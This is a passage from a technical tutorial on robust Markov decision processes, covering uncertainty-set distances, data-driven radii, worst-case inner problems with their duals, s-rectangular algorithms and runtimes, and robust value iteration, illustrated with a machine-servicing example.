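The machine has two possible next states, so $2^S-2=2$. An error of 0.1 in the breakdown probability causes an equal and opposite error in the probability of staying in the working state, so the $L_1$ distance is 0.2. At $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires $2\ln(40)/0.2^2$, or about 185 observations. Reducing the error to 0.02 requires about 4,600. In the machine example, the range of 0 to 0.2 without servicing therefore corresponds to about six months of records, and the range of 0 to 0.04 with servicing corresponds to more than twelve years.

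Each of these ranges can fail 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the owner can allow each action a failure probability of 2.5%. With the same records, the ranges widen to 0.109 and 0.022 either way, and the robust value of servicing falls from 70.3 to 69.8. A model with $S$ states and $A$ actions has $SA$ pairs to cover, and Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, accordingly use

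$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

The number of pairs has little effect on the radius because only its logarithm enters the formula. In a model with 50 states, two actions and 1,000 records of each pair, the radius is 0.27 for a single pair and 0.29 for all hundred. The factor $2^S$ increases the radius far more. If only two next states were possible, the radius for a single pair would be 0.09. With 21 or fewer records per pair, the hundred-pair radius exceeds 2, the greatest possible $L_1$ distance, so the set excludes no distributions. Petrik and Russell note that the total amount of data has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states to give the same confidence.

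A radius of this kind covers only sampling error. It shrinks to zero as records accumulate, even if the machine is wearing out and the old records no longer describe it. An owner who worries about such changes has to add an allowance for them, and can't determine its size from the counts.

### What each distance permits

The $L_1$ distance is one of several choices. *Total variation* is half the $L_1$ distance, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists chi-square and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence among the alternatives. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the sum of each grain's weight times the distance it travels.

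A radius of 0.1 means something different in each of these measures. The table below, where $\bar p$ is the nominal distribution, uses radii that give all four sets the same worst case for running the machine. The last two columns apply the same radii to servicing, first with the nominal breakdown probability of 0.02 and then with an estimate of zero.

| Distance from $\bar p$ to $p$ | Formula | Radius | Highest $p$ from 0.1 | Highest $p$ from 0.02 | Highest $p$ from 0 |
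|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-\bar p_i\rvert$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | $\sum_i (p_i-\bar p_i)^2/\bar p_i$ | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0 |
| KL | $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/\bar p_i)$ | 0.044 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, with working and broken 1 apart | Least probability × distance moved | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Total variation allows the same absolute error in every probability. Chi-square and KL allow smaller absolute errors in small probabilities, which suits estimates from counts, since the frequency of a rare event varies less from sample to sample. However, both divergences are infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a next state that $\bar p$ rules out, so these sets can't add a next state, however large the radius.

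KL and chi-square sets exclude any transition that has zero probability under the nominal model, which matters when that model comes from a short record. Suppose the owner has serviced the machine for 50 days without a breakdown, which happens 36% of the time if the true breakdown probability is 0.02. The estimate is then 0, every KL or chi-square set around it contains only that estimate, and the "robust" value of servicing is 80, the value of a machine that never breaks. One remedy is to start from a prior that gives every conceivable next state some probability. Another is to reverse the KL divergence and limit $\sum_i \bar p_i\ln(\bar p_i/p_i)$, which compares how probable the observed record is under $\bar p$ and under $p$. Early work on robust MDPs used likelihood regions of this kind. After 50 days without a breakdown, an owner could exclude breakdown probabilities above 0.058, because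 they would give such a record less than a 5% chance.

Total variation has the opposite fault. It lets the adversary move probability to any state in the model, including states that cannot come next, such as a warehouse gaining stock that nobody ordered. The modeller then has to forbid these transitions explicitly, which Behzadian and colleagues do by giving any error in their probabilities infinite weight.

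A Wasserstein set can also add next states, but moving probability to a more distant state uses up more of the radius. Suppose there is a third condition, "worn", halfway between working and broken, with a distance of 1 between neighbours. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move a probability of 0.1 from working to worn, but only 0.05 from working to broken. A total variation radius of 0.1 allows 0.1 in both cases. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a Wasserstein ball around each pair's nominal distribution as the standard formulation. A Wasserstein set needs a meaningful distance between states, which is easy to find for stock levels or positions of a robot arm and much harder for medical diagnoses.

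### Confidence regions are larger than necessary

The proof of the guarantee assumed that the true kernel lies in the set, which is sufficient but not necessary. If the machine breaks down less often than the owner's range allows, the kernel is outside the set, but the guarantee still holds because the return is higher than promised. The owner therefore needs only the upper limits to be correct, which takes about 150 records instead of 185, and about 3,750 instead of 4,600.

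Petrik and Russell apply the same idea to larger models. A modeller who knows the order of the states from best to worst needs to consider only the sets $B$ containing the best state, the best two, the best three and so on. This reduces the factor $2^S$ in the radius to $S$. In most problems nobody knows the order in advance, and Petrik and Russell use the smaller uncertainty set mainly to see how much of the caution comes from the inequality.

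The objective behind all this is the *percentile criterion*, which Delage and Mannor studied in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*. It asks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that the owner can promise with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(R(\pi,P)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here the kernel $P$ is drawn from its posterior distribution. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, a result that Behzadian and colleagues credit to Delage and Mannor. A robust MDP gives a valid guarantee that is usually too low, so the aim is to find an uncertainty set that raises it.

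Computing the radius directly from the posterior can shrink the uncertainty set. Petrik and Russell draw many kernels from the posterior and, for each state-action pair, choose the smallest radius around their mean that leaves out less than a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws. For the machine with a uniform prior, 185 days of running give a 95% radius of about 0.04 on the breakdown probability instead of 0.1, and 4,600 days of servicing give about 0.004 instead of 0.02. The robust value of servicing rises from 70.3 to about 74. The Hoeffding radii are larger because the inequality has to hold for every breakdown probability, including those near one half, where frequencies vary most, while the posterior reflects that this machine's probability is small.

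Even these sets, called *credible sets*, are larger than necessary, because they protect every policy and every possible set of values. The owner will use only one policy. Let $\hat v$ be its robust values, and suppose that in each state, for the action $a$ that it takes,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}} p\cdot\hat v\ \le\ p^*_{sa}\cdot\hat v ,$$

where $p^*_{sa}$ is the true next-state distribution. One ordinary Bellman update with the true kernel then can't lower any entry of $\hat v$. Higher inputs to the update never give lower outputs, so repeating it can't lower them either, and the repetitions converge to the true values of the policy. So $\hat v$ is a lower bound. The set has to be pessimistic about only one number for each pair, the expected value of the next state, and errors that leave this number alone don't matter.

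If $\hat v$ were known in advance, one could compute $p\cdot\hat v$ for each kernel drawn from the posterior and find the level that all but a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws exceed. Any set containing at least one distribution at or below that level would do. But $\hat v$ depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), therefore starts with a guess at the values and builds the smallest $L_1$ ball that is safe for that guess. It then solves the robust MDP, adds the new values to the list that the ball must cover, and repeats until the ball is safe for the values it produces. The loop may never end, in which case one can fall back on the credible sets.

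The three constructions were tested on data simulated from known models. In the simplest test, one action led to five states worth 1 to 5, and 200 datasets of each size were generated. At a target of 95% confidence, the guaranteed return should exceed the true return about 5% of the time. It did so 5% of the time with RSVF and never with the Hoeffding or credible sets. RSVF again gave the tightest bounds on RiverSwim, a six-state benchmark, and on a model of a growing animal population, but in these tests the guaranteed return never exceeded the true return with any of the three methods. Tailoring each state-action pair's set to the values removes one source of caution, but much of the remaining caution probably comes from the rectangular adversary.

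Behzadian and colleagues use the values more simply. They bound the gap between the best possible promise and the robust one by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest *span* of any pair's set. The span is the largest difference in expected reward plus discounted next value between any two distributions in the set. The bound is a crude estimate of the gap, since for the machine it is about 49 on a robust value of 70. But it shows that a set of the same volume gives a better promise if it is narrow in the direction that affects the return.

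In an illustration by Behzadian and colleagues, a single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior mean gives these states probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. With an ordinary $L_1$ ball that holds 80% of the posterior draws, the guaranteed return is only −0.06. Because the first two states have the same reward, moving probability between them doesn't change the expected return, so Behzadian and colleagues gave errors in those two probabilities a quarter of the weight. The new ball has about the same volume but half the span, and it raises the guaranteed return to 0.16.

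For a full MDP, their algorithm first solves the nominal model and then gives more weight to next states whose values lie far from the middle. It then recomputes the radius, because the new weights may leave the true kernel outside the set. The table gives their $L_1$ results for equal and optimised weights on five problems at $\delta=0.05$. Each entry is the shortfall of the guarantee from the best nominal return, divided by the absolute value of that return. Lower is better, and where the nominal return is positive, a shortfall of 1 means a guarantee of zero.

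| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Optimising the weights reduced the shortfall by a factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one (geometric means). The frequentist average mostly reflects the improvement on machine replacement, and three of the five frequentist results hardly changed. With little data, the Hoeffding-type radius is so large that the shape of the set makes little difference. The frequentist theorem also requires the modeller to choose the weights without using the data that determine the radius.

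The Bayesian methods also have limits. Their guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. With $\delta = 0.05$, 200 states and two actions, $\delta/(SA)$ is one in 8,000, so the radius for each state-action pair depends on a few extreme draws out of tens of thousands. Behzadian and colleagues call this pair-by-pair construction impractical when there are many states and actions.

### When the distribution over kernels is uncertain

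An owner often knows more than a single range can express. For example, the owner may be certain that the breakdown probability when running lies between 0 and 0.2, and also know that there is at least a one-half chance that it lies between 0.08 and 0.12. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this knowledge with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. The kernel is now random, and the adversary picks its distribution from all those that agree with the stated confidence levels. This model is a distributionally robust MDP in the strict, operations-research sense.

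For the machine, the worst distribution puts half its weight at 0.12 and half at 0.2. If nature draws a new breakdown probability from it every day, the chance of a breakdown on any day is the average, 0.16. Running is then worth 62.2, compared with 54.2 when the owner uses only the outer range. Xu and Mannor showed that such problems reduce in general to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends their approach to more general sets of distributions.

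Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how a distributionally robust MDP reduces to a robust MDP. If nature draws a new kernel every period, independently for each state and unseen by the decision maker, only the mean kernel affects the return. The set of possible mean kernels is always s-rectangular. If it is also closed and convex, the distributionally robust problem has the same value as the robust MDP over that set, whether the adversary must keep one distribution or may change it over time.

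This result depends on the daily redraw, which is a poor model of estimation error. A real machine has one breakdown rate, which the owner doesn't know. If nature draws the rate once and keeps it, the owner expects the average of 70.8 (at 0.12) and 54.2 (at 0.2), which is 62.5. This is close to 62.2, but the owner could also learn the rate from experience and adapt. Finding the best policy for a kernel drawn once is intractable in general, even when the owner knows the distribution exactly and it contains only two kernels.

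Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, build the set of distributions from data by estimating one kernel from each recorded episode, weighting the estimates equally, and allowing every distribution over kernels within a Wasserstein radius of the result. Their guarantee concerns the average return over kernels drawn from the true distribution, which would suit a firm whose machines all differ. However, the radius shrinks very slowly, in inverse proportion to the $m$-th root of the number of observations, where $m$ is the number of states times the number of actions. Halving the radius takes 16 times the data for two states and two actions, and 4,096 times for RiverSwim's twelve state-action pairs. With too few observations, the set includes every distribution over the permitted kernels, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust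 MDP.

### Short lists of kernels

An uncertainty set can also be a short list of complete scenarios rather than a ball with a chosen radius, such as one kernel for each of the two factories that could have made the machine. Evaluating a policy is then easy, since one only has to evaluate it under each kernel in turn. But choosing the best policy is NP-hard even with two kernels and a finite horizon, as Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

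The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each stage, the decision maker assigns one number to the left or right group. The total cost is the sum of the left group under the first kernel and the sum of the right group under the second. The worst-case cost of a deterministic policy is therefore the larger sum, which equals half the total only if an equal division exists. Tossing a coin at every stage would give an expected cost of half the total whether or not an equal division exists, so for randomised policies Li adds a small extra cost that the decision maker can avoid only by not randomising.

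Li also constructs a two-kernel problem in which one policy is better than all its neighbours but has a worst-case cost of 0, while another policy achieves −1. A method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at the first policy, which can't happen in an ordinary MDP with randomised policies.

Linked sets can also break strong duality. In an example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, an owner who commits first can guarantee a return of 1/32, but if the adversary commits first, the owner can always get more. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines how this static problem, with one kernel fixed in advance, relates to a game in which the adversary moves as the process unfolds. According to Li, the game version allows dynamic programming without assuming rectangularity, and Xu and Mannor's model is the case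 in which the adversary randomises. But the adversary in the game may attribute today's breakdown to one factory and tomorrow's to the other.

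## Finding the worst-case transition distribution

The robust Bellman operator contains a minimisation, the *inner problem*. Given a value $v(s')$ for every state, it finds the permitted next-state distribution with the lowest expected value:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s').$$

The worst case is easy to find for the machine because there are only two next states, so the adversary raises the breakdown probability to its upper limit. With three or more next states, the adversary can shift probability in many ways within the same radius, and the worst one depends on the distance that defines the set. The inner problems must also be solved quickly, because one update of a model with 1,000 states and ten actions contains 10,000 of them, and finding a policy takes many updates.

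Suppose an action leads to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal mean is 6.5. (If the reward depends on the next state, one minimises the expected sum of reward and discounted value in the same way.)

### Total variation and contamination

With an $L_1$ radius of 0.4, which is a total variation of 0.2, the adversary can move 0.2 of probability in total, because moving probability from one state to another changes two entries by the same amount. The mean falls most when the adversary moves all of it from the best state to the worst, since each unit moved lowers the mean by 10. The worst-case distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with a mean of 4.5.

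If the radius were large enough, the adversary would remove all the probability from the best state and then take from the second best. In general, it sorts the states by value and moves probability from the top of the list to the bottom. In the example, the mean falls by 5 per unit of $L_1$ radius until the best state has no probability left, at a radius of 1. It then falls by 2.5 per unit until the radius reaches 1.6, when all the probability is on the worst state. Sorting $S$ states takes on the order of $S\log S$ steps. If rewards don't depend on the next state, a single sort is enough for every state-action pair in the update, because they all use the same values.

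One can also get the answer from a maximisation over a single number $\eta$. With a total variation radius of $\tau$ and nominal distribution $\bar p$, the minimum equals

$$\max_{\eta}\ \Big[\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\min\{v(s'),\eta\}-\tau\,\big(\eta-\min_{s'} v(s')\big)\Big].$$

In the example the best choice is $\eta=10$, which gives $6.5-0.2\times 10=4.5$. A maximisation that matches a minimisation in this way is called its *dual*. Every choice of $\eta$ gives a number at or below the true minimum, so a program that stops early with a slightly wrong $\eta$ may underestimate the worst-case value but never overestimates it. The same is true of the duals for the other distances.

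The sorting rule fails when some errors count more than others, as in the weighted sets that Behzadian and colleagues used to tighten their guarantees. Suppose an error in the worst state's probability counts four times as much as an error in either of the other two. Moving a unit of probability from the best state to the worst then uses 5 units of radius and lowers the mean by 10, or 2 per unit of radius. Moving it to the middle state instead uses 2 units and lowers the mean by 5, or 2.5 per unit of radius. The adversary therefore moves probability to the middle state first, and a radius of 0.4 lowers the mean only to 5.5. Once the best state has no probability left, the adversary starts moving the probability it added to the middle state on to the worst.

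*Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) tracks such moves with a *homotopy* method. The method starts at a radius of zero, where the worst-case distribution is the nominal one, and follows that distribution as the radius grows. Exactly two probabilities change at any moment, one falling and one rising, so the method only has to find the pair that lowers the mean fastest as the radius grows, and switch to another pair when that one can change no further. It produces the whole curve of worst-case mean against radius, which is useful for s-rectangular sets.

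A *contamination* set at rate $\varepsilon$ contains every mixture that gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to the nominal distribution and weight $\varepsilon$ to any other distribution whatever. The adversary puts its whole share on the worst state, so the minimum is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,v(s')+\varepsilon\,\min_{s'}v(s').$$

At a contamination rate of 0.2, the worst-case expected value is $0.8\times 6.5+0.2\times 0=5.2$, and the distribution is (0.4, 0.24, 0.36). No sorting is needed because the formula uses only the nominal mean and the lowest value. Contamination at 0.2 is milder than a total variation of 0.2 because the adversary has to shrink every nominal probability by a fifth, including the one on the worst state, and can't choose where to take the probability from.

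### Chi-square

For a chi-square set, write each permitted distribution as $p(s')=\bar p(s')\,(1+h(s'))$, where $h$ is the proportional change in each probability. The changes must average zero under the nominal distribution, and their average square can't exceed the radius $\rho$. The mean then changes by the covariance between $h$ and $v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance is never below $-\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the values. If $m$ and $\sigma^2$ are the nominal mean and variance of the next state's value, the minimum is

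$$m-\sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2},\qquad\text{reached at}\qquad p(s')=\bar p(s')\Big[1-\sqrt{\rho/\sigma^2}\,\big(v(s')-m\big)\Big].$$

The variance in the example is 15.25, so a radius of 0.16 gives a worst-case expected value of $6.5-1.56=4.94$. The worst-case distribution is about (0.32, 0.35, 0.33). The middle state gains probability as well as the worst one, because its value of 5 is also below the mean.

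The formula stops being valid when the bracket turns negative for the best state, which happens once

$$\rho>\frac{\sigma^2}{(\max v-m)^2}.$$

The limit in the example is 1.24. Above it, the formula describes a "distribution" with a negative probability and makes the worst case look too bad. At a radius of 2 it gives 0.98, when the true minimum is 1.27, and at a radius of 4 it gives $-1.31$, although no state is worth less than 0. The limit can be much lower. If the only good outcome is a jackpot with a nominal probability of 0.01, the formula already fails at a radius of about 0.01. A dual that holds for every radius is

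$$\max_{\eta}\ \Big[\eta-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\big(\max\{\eta-v(s'),0\}\big)^2}\ \Big].$$

States worth more than $\eta$ get no probability at all in the worst-case distribution.

### KL and the exponential tilt

The KL set has no formula as short as the square root, but its dual has a single variable and a worst-case distribution that is easy to recognise. Instead of forbidding distributions beyond the radius $\rho$, charge the adversary a price $\lambda>0$ for its distance from the nominal model and credit it with $\lambda\rho$:

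$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')+\lambda\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}-\rho\Big].$$

For any distribution within the radius, the second term is zero or negative. The result is therefore never above the true minimum, whatever the price. For a fixed $\lambda$, setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

$$v(s')+\lambda\Big[\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}+1\Big]=\text{constant},$$

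where the constant is the same for every state and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p_\lambda(s')=\frac{\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}}{\sum_{x}\bar p(x)\,e^{-v(x)/\lambda}}.$$

This is the *exponential tilt*. It multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks as the state's value rises, then rescales. Some methods for training language models on human preferences apply the same tilt to training examples. Putting $p_\lambda$ back into the objective leaves

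$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \Big[-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big].$$

The bracket is concave in $\lambda$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the maximum.

At $\lambda=10$, the three nominal probabilities become 0.184, 0.182 and 0.2, which sum to 0.566. Dividing by that sum gives (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), with a mean of 4.86. The KL distance from the nominal distribution is about 0.084, so this is the worst distribution for a radius of that size. At $\lambda=5$, the mean falls to 3.25 and the radius is 0.32. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the worst state. The radius there is $\ln(1/0.2)=1.61$, and a larger radius doesn't change the worst-case distribution.

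KL and chi-square give similar distributions here because, when two distributions are close, the KL divergence is roughly half the chi-square distance. A chi-square radius of 0.16 therefore corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.08.

### Wasserstein

Put the three states on a line, with neighbours 1 apart, and let $d(s',x)$ be the distance between states $s'$ and $x$. The dual is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\min_{x}\big\{v(x)+\lambda\,d(s',x)\big\}-\lambda\rho\Big].$$

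Here $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For a given $\lambda$, the probability in each state moves to the state with the lowest sum of value and distance penalty. In the example, the value falls by 5 per unit of distance. If $\lambda$ is above 5, no probability moves, and if it is below 5, all of it moves to the worst state. The maximum is at $\lambda=5$, where a radius of 0.2 gives $6.5-5\times 0.2=5.5$.

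Several distributions reach this minimum. The adversary can move probability 0.1 from the best state to the worst, 0.2 from the best to the middle, or 0.2 from the middle to the worst. These options tie because the values are evenly spaced. If the middle state had value 2 instead of 5, the drop in value would be 8 from the best state to the middle and only 2 from the middle to the worst, so the adversary would move 0.2 from the best state to the middle.

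Evaluating this dual at one value of the dual variable takes $S^2$ comparisons, one for each pair of states, unless the distances have structure that reduces the number. Evaluating the other duals takes only one pass over the states.

### The five sets side by side

| Set | Radius or rate | Worst-case distribution | Worst-case mean | Smallest radius that brings the mean to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
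| $L_1$ | 0.4 | (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) | 4.50 | 0.40 |
| Contamination | 0.2 | (0.40, 0.24, 0.36) | 5.20 | 0.31 |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 4.94 | 0.26 |
| KL | 0.084 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 4.86 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), among others | 5.50 | 0.40 |

The radii are not equivalent, so the column of means doesn't rank the sets by caution. Any set can reach 4.5 with a large enough radius, as the last column shows. That column would change with different values or nominal probabilities.

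Inequalities between distances give a rough conversion between radii. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL radius of 0.08 keeps the adversary within a total variation of 0.2. But the worst-case mean over the KL set is 4.89, well above the 4.5 for the total variation set, because the KL set fills only part of the total variation set.

### When the actions share a budget

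With an sa-rectangular set, one solves the inner problem separately for each action. When the actions in a state share a budget, the adversary's best division of it and the owner's best mix of actions depend on each other, so they seem to require one large joint optimisation.

For convex sets, strong duality allows the adversary to commit first without changing the value. The owner then takes whichever action is best, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing one action far below the others. Its best choice is to bring all of them under the lowest common ceiling that its budget allows. Ho and coauthors turned this shortcut into an algorithm in 2018, and *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, develops it further. The algorithm guesses a ceiling and computes, for each action, the smallest budget that brings the action's value down to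 it. If the total is within the budget, the next guess is lower, and otherwise it is higher. Each guess halves the remaining range, a procedure known as *bisection*, so 17 guesses narrow a range of 100 to less than 0.001.

For the machine with the shared error budget, using the whole budget of 1 on a single action raises the breakdown probability by 0.1 for running or by 0.02 for servicing. The robust values for this set are 71.13 for a working machine and 44.02 for a broken one. With these as tomorrow's values and a breakdown probability of $p$, running is worth $74.02-24.40p$ today and servicing is worth $72.02-24.40p$.

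| Ceiling tried | Budget needed for running | Budget needed for servicing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.30 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 71.00 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 71.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The first ceiling is affordable and the second isn't. The search settles at 71.13, where the adversary has spent its whole budget.

The slopes determine the owner's mix. Each unit of budget lowers the value of running by 2.44 and the value of servicing by 0.49. The owner picks the mix that gives the adversary no reason to shift budget between the two actions. If $x$ is the probability of running, this requires $2.44x=0.49(1-x)$, so $x=1/6$, the same mix as before. Evaluating a fixed policy needs a different bisection, because the adversary then concentrates its budget on the actions the policy takes.

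For a given action, finding the smallest budget that reaches a ceiling reverses the inner problem by fixing the mean and minimising the distance, as in the last column of the table of five sets. For $L_1$ sets, the homotopy method has already traced the whole curve of mean against radius, so the algorithm can read the budget off it. Because the curve is piecewise linear, the search can also move directly between its breakpoints and finish with an exact answer.

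The approach extends to other distances, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, show. They treat weighted 1-norms, weighted 2-norms (which include chi-square), KL and reversed KL. For KL, the smallest radius at which the mean falls to a target $\beta$ is

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \Big[-\beta\alpha-\ln\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-\alpha v(s')}\Big],$$

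where $\alpha$ is $1/\lambda$ and the minimising distribution is again the exponential tilt. For a target of 4.5 in the three-state example, the maximum is at $\alpha=0.121$ and gives the radius of 0.12 in the table. Their proof also supplies an upper limit for the search, $\ln(1/\min\bar p)/(\beta-\min v)$, which is 0.36 here.

All this requires the budget to be a sum of separate distances, one for each action, so the method doesn't cover factor sets or ellipsoids that tie together the errors of different actions. The 2018 paper listed Wasserstein sets as future work, and they aren't among the four distances treated in 2026.

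### What one update costs

In an ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, updating all the values once takes on the order of $AS^2$ steps. Ho and colleagues give the following orders for s-rectangular sets, omitting logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy.

| Update | Order of the number of steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | $AS^2$ |
| Weighted 1-norm | $AS^2\log S$ |
| KL or reversed KL | $AS^2\log A$ |
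| Weighted 2-norm, including chi-square | $AS^3$ |
| Any of these sets with a general-purpose solver | $A^3S^3$ |

The 2-norm requires the most computation of the specialised cases because the algorithm must track which probabilities have reached zero. The square-root formula does not account for probabilities reaching zero.

Measured times also favour the homotopy method, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. In 2018, Ho and colleagues timed single updates against Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, on randomly generated models and an inventory problem. For one state-action pair in models with 50 to 400 states, the homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster with equal weights and about 100 times faster with unequal ones. For s-rectangular sets, the speedup was usually between 1,000 and 10,000 times, and it reached 49,000 times on random models with 200 states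 and 200 actions. The s-rectangular update took about ten times as long as an ordinary update.

The 2026 experiments, on random models with up to 100 states and 100 actions, show smaller gains. A single update was 10 to 280 times faster than with Gurobi for 1-norm sets, and 30 to 300 times faster than with MOSEK, another commercial package, for KL sets. Part of the difference from 2018 is probably because the later experiments used a much newer version of Gurobi and swapped the maximum and minimum before passing the problem to the solver, which made the problem easier to solve. The models were also smaller.

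The 2026 paper also compares its 1-norm method with the 2021 homotopy method from *Partial Policy Iteration*. The times below are how many seconds each method takes to reach a complete solution at a discount factor of 0.99, repeating its update until the values converge.

| Problem | Homotopy method (2021) | New method (2026) | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states, 10 actions | 0.11 | 0.32 | 9.35 |
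| Random, 100 states, 10 actions | 379 | 23 | 1,081 |
| Random, 100 states, 100 actions | 4,241 | 104 | 32,160 |
| Inventory | 2.6 | 5.1 | 109 |
| Blackjack | 30 | 78 | 1,062 |
| Taxi | 31 | 560 | 10,059 |

The older method was faster on all fifteen standard benchmarks that Ho and colleagues tested, and by a factor of 18 on Taxi, which has 500 states. Their conclusion that it is competitive on small problems but scales less well is true of the random models. A likely reason for the difference is that each action leads to only a few possible next states in most of the benchmarks, but to 30% of all states in the random models. Someone choosing between the two methods should therefore consider the number of next states per action before the total number of states.

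The choice of distance also affects solution time. On the largest random models, a complete solution took 104 seconds with the 1-norm, 370 with reversed KL, 547 with KL and 590 with the 2-norm. On Taxi, KL took eight times as long as the 1-norm.

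## Computing the robust policy when the nominal model is known

A fast solution to the inner problem gives one update of the values, but finding a policy takes many. Most of the methods for organising these updates come from ordinary MDPs. Some carry over unchanged, while others need modification. For several years, researchers believed that one of these methods, policy gradient, worked on far more problems than it does.

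### Robust value iteration

The simplest method starts from any state values, such as all zeros, and applies the robust Bellman operator repeatedly. In each round, it finds the worst permitted next-state distribution for every state and action under the current values, adds the reward to the discounted mean value of the next state under that distribution, and keeps the best action in each state.

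For the machine with independent errors, the adversary can raise the breakdown probability to 0.2 for running and 0.04 for servicing. In round one all future values are zero, so breakdowns do no harm yet and running wins with 10 against 8. A broken machine gets the value −20. In round two the owner compares

$$10+0.9\,[0.8\times 10+0.2\times(-20)]=13.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 8+0.9\,[0.96\times 10+0.04\times(-20)]=15.92,$$

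and switches to servicing.

| Round | Run | Run with servicing | New value, working | New value, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | −20 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 15.92 | 15.92 | −11 |
| 3 | 19.48 | 21.36 | 21.36 | −5.67 |
| 63 | 68.29 | 70.18 | 70.18 | 43.16 |

The values converge because the operator is a *contraction*. If two sets of values differ by at most $d$ in every state, their averages under any one next-state distribution also differ by at most $d$. Their lowest averages differ by at most $d$ too, because the adversary chooses from the same distributions for both sets. Choosing the best action can't widen the gap, and discounting reduces it to at most $\gamma d$. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between the current values and the optimal robust values by at most $\gamma$.

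While the method runs, the size of the last change bounds the unknown distance to the optimum. If a round changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, all later changes add up to at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon\gamma$, so the new values are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and the method can stop.

The policy that is best for these approximate values may still be slightly wrong. With values within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, a bad action can look too good by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and the best one too bad by the same amount. Each decision then loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$, and over all discounted days the loss in robust value is at most

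$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound holds for any values within $\varepsilon$, however one found them. Once the stopping test is met, a tighter bound holds for the policy selected in the last round. Updating the values with that policy held fixed would have produced the same small change, so the policy's robust value is also within $\varepsilon\gamma$ of the final values, and its loss is at most $2\varepsilon\gamma$.

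With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the machine example passes the test in round 63. The general bound on the loss is 1.8 and the better one is 0.18, but the true loss is zero because the method has chosen servicing in every round since the second. Running is better only if the value of a working machine exceeds that of a broken one by less than 13.9, and from round two on the difference is about 27 or more. The last 61 rounds only refine the values. Reducing the error tenfold takes 22 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 230 at $\gamma=0.99$.

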